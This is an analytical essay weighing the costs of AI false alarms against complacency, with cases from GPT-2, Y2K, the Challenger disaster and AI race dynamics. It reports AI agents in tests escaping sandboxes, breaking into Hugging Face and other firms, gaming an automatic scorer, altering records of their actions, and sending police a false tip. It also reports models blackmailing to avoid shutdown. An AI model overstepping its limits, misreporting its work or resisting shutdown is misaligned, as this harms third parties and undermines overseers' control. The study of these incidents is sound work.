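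Stark and measured advocates may also need each other. Sociologists call it the radical flank effect when extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable. The bills of December 2026 would fit this pattern. After a month in which people who build AI talked openly about extinction, a licensing system no longer sounded extreme. Sacks's attacks on Anthropic fit the opposite theory, that radicals discredit moderates by association. Both effects could easily be real, and each could be stronger with different politicians.

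The record can't show whether alarm has helped regulation more than it has hurt it. It consists of perhaps half a dozen episodes over less than four years, most of them in two countries, and nobody assigned the warnings at random. AI also improved enormously in that time, so a plea that failed in 2023 might have succeeded in 2026 with the same wording. The record does rule out the strong version of Amodei's claim, because the starkest warnings so far came in September 2026, and three months later Congress was considering stricter rules for AI than it had before.

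## Which has cost more so far, complacency or false alarm?

Complacency about AI has probably done more harm than false alarm so far, though neither has done a great deal. The best-known false alarm delayed the release of a language model by nine months. In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into the systems of companies unconnected to those tests, in one case after the developer had missed several warning signs. But nobody has tried the most expensive precautions yet, and the worst disasters feared from AI haven't happened, so we can't tell from the record which mistake would do more harm in the long run.

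### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A precaution that costs C whatever happens and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L, because the average loss without it (that probability times L) is then greater than C. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide, for example, when a forecast of frost justifies salting the roads.

Suppose an AI lab could delay a model for a month of security checks. The delay would cost $50 million and would prevent a breach that does $1 billion of damage. Delaying is worth the money if the chance of a breach without the checks is above 5 percent, which is $50 million divided by $1 billion. If the chance is 10 percent, the lab should delay, because the average loss without the checks is $100 million.

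Nine times out of ten, though, there would have been no breach anyway, and the delay will look like a waste of $50 million. Ten labs in this position would together spend $500 million and prevent, on average, one breach costing $1 billion. So a long list of false alarms doesn't show that people are too cautious. Someone who acts whenever the risk is just above 5 percent should expect about 19 false alarms for every real one.

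The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If the checks catch only one breach in five, they prevent an average of $200 million in damage per breach, and the threshold rises to 25 percent. As with Asha and Boris, the decision depends on how far the action lowers the risk.

Precautions can also be dangerous. Suppose the delay creates a 1 percent chance that a careless rival takes the lead and does $2 billion of damage. That adds $20 million to the average cost, which raises the threshold to 7 percent for perfect checks and 35 percent for the checks that catch one breach in five.

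Such side effects are common. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists 29 kinds of research that might help prevent human extinction, and discusses how each could do harm. For example, a safety technique that works on today's AI but fails on more powerful AI could make people feel safe when they aren't. Critch and Krueger wrote that if they had left out everything with a possible bad side effect, they would have had "a very empty document".

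Hugging Face ran into another side effect in July 2026, while investigating the attack on it by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attacker's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a model without those restrictions that they could run on their own computers. They said this wasn't an argument against safeguards.

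### Price's "big bang, low bar"

When L is the whole human population, even a precaution that leads to many deaths can have a low threshold. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a ten-year ban on advanced AI delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. The ban would lead to 60 million deaths over the decade. If it permanently removed the risk of an extinction that would kill eight billion people, it would be worth having at any probability of extinction above 0.75 percent.

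In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. On those estimates, the specialist should support this imaginary ban and the superforecaster should oppose it. If the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 7.5 percent and both should oppose it. The choice therefore depends heavily on small differences in the estimated risk and on how well the ban is expected to work.

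The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, and that commentators on AI often forget this. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction should similarly carry most of the burden of proof.

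His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned six months earlier that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail, and the night before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

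*Challenger* is an easy case, because waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm, and the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Price acknowledges that expertise is less clear-cut for AI, where leading scientists disagree. His principle best supports precautions that take few resources, such as investigating a danger or paying people to test for it. Whether to ban a technology is a harder question, because C is then large too.

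Price also considers an objection called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a billion billion people by magic if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if L is large enough, C/L is smaller than any probability you could give his threat, so under the rule you should hand over the wallet. Price replies that AI is different because the worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

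That is a good reply for AI risk as a whole. It is less useful for judging a particular project, whose effect on the risk may be tiny. A project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which would justify spending $80 million at $10 million a life. But nobody could check such a small effect, so a donor can reasonably insist on evidence that a project has some effect before multiplying that effect by eight billion lives.

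### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text it was given. One sample was a fairly convincing news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, and called the decision an experiment. Many journalists reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

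Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

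Delaying the full model's release probably prevented little misuse, because no wave of fake news followed once anyone could use it in November. The lack of misuse before then is weaker evidence, since it could mean that holding the model back had worked. People did later use AI to produce spam and propaganda on a large scale, but with much better models.

The alarm about GPT-2 was therefore false, but the caution did little harm. Some researchers waited nine months for a model that OpenAI surpassed the following year. Meanwhile, OpenAI had time to look for misuse and gained experience releasing a model in stages, which companies now do with much more dangerous models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic at first made Claude Mythos Preview available only to certain customers.

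The more lasting damage may have been to OpenAI's credibility. Skeptics still bring up GPT-2 when a lab says a model is dangerous. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by saying how likely it thought serious misuse was. If it had said 5 percent, nobody could fairly have called the warning wrong when nothing happened.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to take warnings less seriously after earlier ones proved false. The best evidence for it comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone can see whether they were right.

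About three quarters of American tornado warnings used to be false alarms. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than expected in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This is a correlation, but they allowed for the strength of the tornado and the number of people in its path. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had made little difference to who evacuated.

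A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a remedy. Participants had to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms didn't help much. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more, as they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

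People who warn about AI can take the same approach. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent allows for the possibility that nothing happens, whereas the engineer in Cal Newport's story was certain and lost some of his listeners' trust. Polls from September 2026 suggest that the American public is still listening. But the weather research involves dozens of warnings about a familiar danger, and people have never lived through an AI catastrophe that would remind them why the warnings matter.

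### The Year 2000 bug

A successful precaution can look just like a false alarm. Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits, so their programmers feared that on January 1, 2000, computers would read "00" as 1900 and that banks, power stations and hospitals would fail. Governments and companies spent years repairing the software. The US Commerce Department estimated that this cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong when the date arrived, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

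Programmers who had done the repairs were understandably annoyed. They had found real errors, and some of those they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

Countries and small businesses that did little to prepare for Y2K also had few problems, which is a better argument for the skeptics than the quiet New Year. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money was wasted and that it would have been cheaper to fix many systems after they failed. Defenders of the spending answer that the unprepared relied less on computers and benefited from software repairs that others had paid for. Both sides could be right, since the repairs to banks and power grids may have been essential while much of the rest was unnecessary.

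The same problem will arise with AI. If labs slow down and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the slowdown worked and critics will say there was never any danger. Researchers could judge better by checking, as they did with the Year 2000 bug, what the precautions caught and what happened to people who didn't take them.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran them in a sandbox, a test environment supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

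The first signs of trouble came about two months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw that agents had turned a software tool into a message board, and that some had reached the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring system raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents compromised the same tool and caused an outage.

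Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until July 20, 12 days after the main attack began and more than three weeks after the June alert.

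By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, seen some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They had also used people's accounts on other services and read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and bring in outside investigators.

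OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack by saying that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to investigate, later reported worse behavior. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce answers without doing the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also altered records of what they had done.

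Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's announcement. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Like Lambert, who defended the agents, Woodward overlooks the limits they ignored, though he spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings.

OpenAI admits that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Such signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, and the staff on duty in June may have seen many harmless alerts before. But stopping a test is cheap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-day stop would have cost $200,000 and the breach cost everyone involved $20 million. Stopping would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 1 percent chance of preventing the breach. It is hard to think of realistic figures that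 would justify carrying on.

OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack, tightened the isolation of its tests and began to monitor agents' reasoning and actions more closely. It accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken tools in ways nobody intended, so better isolation alone won't be enough.

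### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic started looking for similar problems two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it checked 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic had therefore failed to notice attacks for up to seven months, and the two victims it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

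In each case Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. Another published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before an automatic check removed it. A third broke into one company's application, realized the company was real, and stopped.

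Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models, as OpenAI's had been. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped. In September Anthropic said the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same test, it usually continued attacking, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time. In a simulation of the package incident, the model responsible took a seriously harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models.

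There had been earlier signs here too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen that the model would take misaligned actions to complete a task, but didn't believe it had dangerous goals. That judgment may well have been correct, but a model without dangerous goals can still break into a company if it prioritizes finishing a test highly enough.

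A company can worry a great deal about AI and still be complacent about the particular thing that goes wrong. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. But this work overlooked tests, especially those built by outside partners. Human reviewers also dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. This is what the cry-wolf effect would look like inside a lab, though Anthropic doesn't say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers less careful.

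Two other cases involved simpler mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs and affected real people and organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had deliberately given the model internet access. It no longer gives models that access as standard in such tests. On July 18, a smaller Claude model that Anthropic had set to work on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. It never reached a detective because the police website had marked it as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*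 (2026) lists it among several cases that had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It now blocks models in real time when they try to escape a test, and asks outside testers to tell models exactly what they may attack.

Almost all of these incidents happened during safety tests, a precaution with dangers of its own that the labs had underestimated. This isn't a reason to stop testing, since a lab that never tested would learn about the same behavior from its customers.

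### Comparing the two records

| Episode | Main cost | Can anyone undo it? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Nine months' wait for the full model | Mostly | Outside researchers and OpenAI |
| Year 2000 repairs | About $100 billion in the US, partly wasted | No, but some of it bought better systems | Companies, taxpayers and customers |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Stolen code and secrets, repairs, lost training time | Partly | Hugging Face, other account holders and OpenAI |
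| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Stolen data, repairs, weeks of paused work | Partly | Outside organizations and Anthropic |

The Year 2000 repairs cost far more than everything else in the table, but they had little to do with AI and weren't clearly a false alarm. Among the AI cases, complacency did more damage. It also caused delays, because both labs had to stop work they might have been able to continue if they had taken more care earlier.

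A lab can release a delayed model later, but changing Hugging Face's passwords won't make anyone forget what they have read. Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped to find a cure, some patients will die waiting for that cure.

The harms also fell on different people. OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-2 and bore much of the burden itself, while its test harmed Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part. Labs have a reason to take too few precautions when others bear part of the damage. In the earlier example, a $50 million delay was worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion breach was above 5 percent. If the lab would bear only a quarter of the damage, it saves money by delaying only when the chance is above 20 percent. Between 5 and 20 percent, the delay would benefit society overall but lose the lab money. Making labs pay for all the damage they cause would remove this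 conflict, at least for damage they can afford.

The comparison is incomplete, partly because nobody has published the full dollar cost of the breaches. It also leaves out harder cases. Adam Raine's family blames a chatbot for his death, and if carelessness by AI companies has contributed to suicides, complacency has done much more harm than the theft of data. Exaggerated warnings may have played a small part in the political backlash of 2025, but nobody knows how much harm that did.

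False alarms about AI have also done little harm because people mostly ignored the most demanding advice, such as the 2023 call for a six-month pause. GPT-2 shows that a short delay to one model does little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about a ban lasting decades. Todd documented that forecasters have tended to expect AI progress to be slower than it was, which suggests that people have more often prepared too late than too early, but underestimating the speed of progress isn't the same as underestimating the danger.

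The modest damage from complacency so far also does not show that complacency is safe. Before *Challenger*, NASA had launched 24 shuttles without losing one. If the engineers were right that about one launch in 100 would end in disaster, there was a 79 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. If the managers' figure of one in 100,000 was right, the chance was almost 100 percent. So the successful launches gave NASA very little reason to believe its managers over its engineers.

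## Can predictions of AI catastrophe help to bring it about?

Predictions of AI catastrophe can probably help bring it about, mainly because people who fear what someone else's AI might do have built their own. There is little sign that such predictions make safety researchers give up. In experiments, text about hostile AI can make small models behave worse, but developers can largely correct this by adding text about AI that behaves well.

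Amodei calls belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling but does not explain how. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumor that it is failing makes everyone withdraw their money. Amodei presumably means that the belief is similarly false now but could become true if enough people acted on it. The weaker claim that the belief makes catastrophe somewhat more likely is easier to defend.

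### Giving up

Predictions of AI catastrophe can make it more likely if they convince people that trying to prevent it is useless, because those people will then try less. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers together cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, and every researcher contributes equally. A book that persuades 100 of them to quit raises the risk to 11 percent. If the book also inspires 200 other people to join the field, the risk falls to 9 percent.

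To show that this kind of resignation is a serious problem, someone would need evidence that predictions of doom convinced people that nothing would help, that these people then did less, and that their work would have lowered the risk. A researcher could randomly assign applicants for a safety fellowship to read either that alignment is hopeless or that it is merely hard, and count how many in each group take up their places.

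The existing evidence mostly suggests that predictions of AI catastrophe do not help to bring it about. Frightening messages seldom backfire, the most worried lab employees tend to campaign or keep working, and donors expect to give AI safety more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. However, Yudkowsky worked less hard once he thought survival was very unlikely. The evidence may also leave out some people, such as a student who reads that everyone will die and never applies for a safety job.

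A different kind of resignation has had a much clearer effect. Some people who feared advanced AI decided that nobody could prevent it and concluded that they should build it themselves.

### "Someone other than Google"

In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI".

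Altman was fatalistic about whether people would build advanced AI, but not about how it would turn out. He wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit and safety to be "a first-class requirement". An email that OpenAI later published shows he planned to require the board's approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

Fear of Google's lab DeepMind also encouraged OpenAI to spend more. In February 2016, Greg Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if the lab won. In another email, published in The Tech Emails Files, OpenAI's founders told Musk they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,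 is roughly what this report calls advanced AI). Musk also insisted that OpenAI raise billions of dollars to be relevant compared with Google, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

These emails became public through a legal fight between Musk and OpenAI, and each side had reason to choose the ones that helped its case. But the founders wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit, so they probably weren't pretending to be afraid.

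Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, reasoned in a similar way. Amodei writes that a careful company could lower the overall risk because rivals would copy its safety techniques and practices. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, adds that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. On this argument, careful people who refuse to build AI leave the field to people who are less careful. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

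This reply works only if the founders' greater care reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the added competition increases it. Suppose a careless lab working alone would build advanced AI with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful lab, whose AI would have a 15 percent chance, then enters the race. Each lab is equally likely to finish first, but the competition makes the careless lab hurry, which raises its risk to 30 percent. The overall risk is now 22.5 percent, so the careful lab has made the world more dangerous. If competition had raised the careless lab's risk only to 22 percent, the overall risk would have fallen to 18.5 percent.

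It would be much stronger if the careful lab's example also made the careless lab safer. Amodei's Race to the Top is meant to have this effect, but the main evidence that it does is his own account of how rivals reacted to losing recruits.

OpenAI's founders were right that others would have tried to build advanced AI without them. DeepMind already existed and had Google's money. But people have now used the same argument to justify several labs. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful, and Musk later started xAI. Everyone who starts a lab for this reason has to believe they will be more careful than the people already building AI, and they can't all be right. Each new lab also makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

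### The missile gap

A race can also start because each side wrongly thinks the other is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of talking about an AI race separately from the risks of an actual race. They warn that developers may cut corners on safety and that conflict may become more likely, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, argues that a race makes safety precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that a perceived race would make everyone rush out unsafe AI, not that the country would fall behind.

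The best-known precedent is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, and they pushed for a crash program to catch up. By 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had four of these missiles, while the United States had about forty, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined them. The crash program hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

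The fear later came partly true. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, but the American buildup had also left their country with fewer missiles and a reason to catch up.

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a Nazi atomic bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still considers the scientists right to go ahead, given how little they knew that year. A false belief that a rival is racing can therefore be reasonable, and better intelligence about the rival is more useful than telling people to calm down.

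Good intelligence about AI is hard to get. Analysts can't judge a model's abilities from satellite photographs the way they can count missiles, and a government can exaggerate those abilities fairly easily.

### Is China racing?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Altman, as early as 2017, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

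The article argues that American companies and politicians have misread China's plans. The Chinese government's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which it probably would have done if it were racing to build superintelligence. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do say they want to build AGI, so there is a commercial race even if the state hasn't joined it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it.

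A small piece of evidence suggests that American talk of a race already has some effect in China. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz and others also cite the race as an argument against regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents.

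*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack to prevent that. If nuclear deterrence would still work, the advantage wouldn't be decisive, and there is less reason to race. A country that hurries is also more likely to lose control of what it builds. Governments also compete for advantages short of total dominance, and the argument is weaker against those races.

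A prediction could be dangerous even if it is accurate. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. If warnings convince these leaders that superintelligence is real, they may take its dangers more seriously but also become more afraid of a rival's data centers.

The most extreme predictions may be the least likely to cause a race. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, nobody gains by building it first. Racing makes more sense to someone who thinks AI is extremely powerful and careful people could control it, but the wrong people might get it first. Amodei's view is close to this, since he says authoritarian states must not be first. He may be right, but his warning gives governments a reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

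### Did the doomers advertise AI?

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near sped up the technology they wanted to slow down. He thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI instead.

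Part of Marcus's case is out of date. He argued that the doomers had oversold AI, citing a 2025 list of things language models couldn't do reliably, including reasoning and planning. A year later, an AI model had solved a Millennium Problem. Governments and investors would probably have wanted such a technology even if nobody had called it dangerous.

But the charge can hold even if AI is powerful. A warning that AI could decide wars also gives generals a reason to want it, and the warning is more persuasive if it is true. The founding of OpenAI shows that warnings can lead people to build AI as well as criticize it. It is much harder to tell how many investors or officials reacted to warnings in the same way, because ChatGPT gave them another reason to be excited about AI at about the same time.

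### What AI learns from stories about AI

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Some of that text describes AIs that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on those descriptions to predict what an AI assistant would do. Amodei lists this among the ways AI could go wrong. The researcher Alex Turner called it "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

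Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained others on ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well.

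They then asked the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asked whether the model would design its successor to serve its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers repeated the test after further training, in which the models learned to chat, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer:

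| Text about AI | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text about bad AI throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra text about bad AI, late only | 67% | 42% |
| Extra text about good AI throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Extra text about good AI, late only | 6% | 14% |

A model that answered at random would score 50 percent, so the ordinary model's 45 percent doesn't show that it leaned toward bad behavior. The 51 percent is also close to chance. The 67 percent is clearer evidence that text about bad AI can make a model worse.

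Further training had mixed effects. Afterward, the model that had read about bad AI throughout its initial training behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a model that has learned to recognize bad behavior is easier to train out of it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only in about the last tenth of the initial training, much of the harm remained. The benefit of good examples also lasted.

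The models had trained on invented documents that described the same situations as the test questions. But good examples still cut misaligned answers from 40 percent to 6 percent on questions about situations the documents hadn't covered. A multiple-choice test also can't show what a model would do when it has tools and a long task. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of about the same size, gave the misaligned answer only 8 percent of the time after its own further training, so good examples aren't the only way to get a low score.

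### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic found similar results with much more capable models. In 2025 it reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chats, so it hadn't prepared the model to act on its own with tools. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how an AI behaves in such stories, which it had most likely learned from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

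The researchers then trained a model on invented stories about admirable AIs, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Blackmail fell from 65 percent of tests to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

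This supports the science fiction explanation but doesn't prove it, because good stories could improve a model whatever had caused its bad behavior. The two groups' results on fiction also differ. Tice and colleagues found that stories alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than direct descriptions of AIs making hard choices. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and their stories explained why the AI characters acted as they did.

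Neither result is a good reason to stop writing about AI risk. Decades of stories about hostile machines are already in the training text, so one more article makes almost no difference to a model, though it may matter a lot to human readers. Filtering can work, but Tice and colleagues' filter flagged about 9 percent of their initial training text and helped much less than good examples did. They suggest saving filtering for especially risky material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor an AI's reasoning. Developers can add good examples, though doing so lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points in Tice and colleagues' small models.

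Good examples won't solve everything. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which was part of the problem with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also prompt people to act in ways that make it false, as warnings about the Year 2000 bug partly did. The blackmail test is a small example from AI. Anthropic changed how it trained Claude because of its 2025 findings, and Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, scored zero on the same kind of test.

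An accurate forecast is hard to publish when the forecast itself changes what people do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if people expect no catastrophe, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of risk they expect. If a trusted forecaster announces 30 percent, people work harder to prevent one and the risk falls to 15 percent. If the forecaster announces zero, the risk stays at 30 percent. Only a forecast of 20 percent is accurate, because it lowers the risk by 10 points, from 30 to 20.

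In this example, the 30 percent forecast is too high, but it leaves the world safer than the accurate forecast does. A forecaster might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but this works only as long as people believe the forecaster. If the forecast is so high that people conclude nothing can help, it could make the world less safe.

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving two probabilities of catastrophe, such as 30 percent if labs carry on as they are and 10 percent if governments make them slow down. If the labs do slow down and no catastrophe happens, that doesn't show the 30 percent estimate was wrong.
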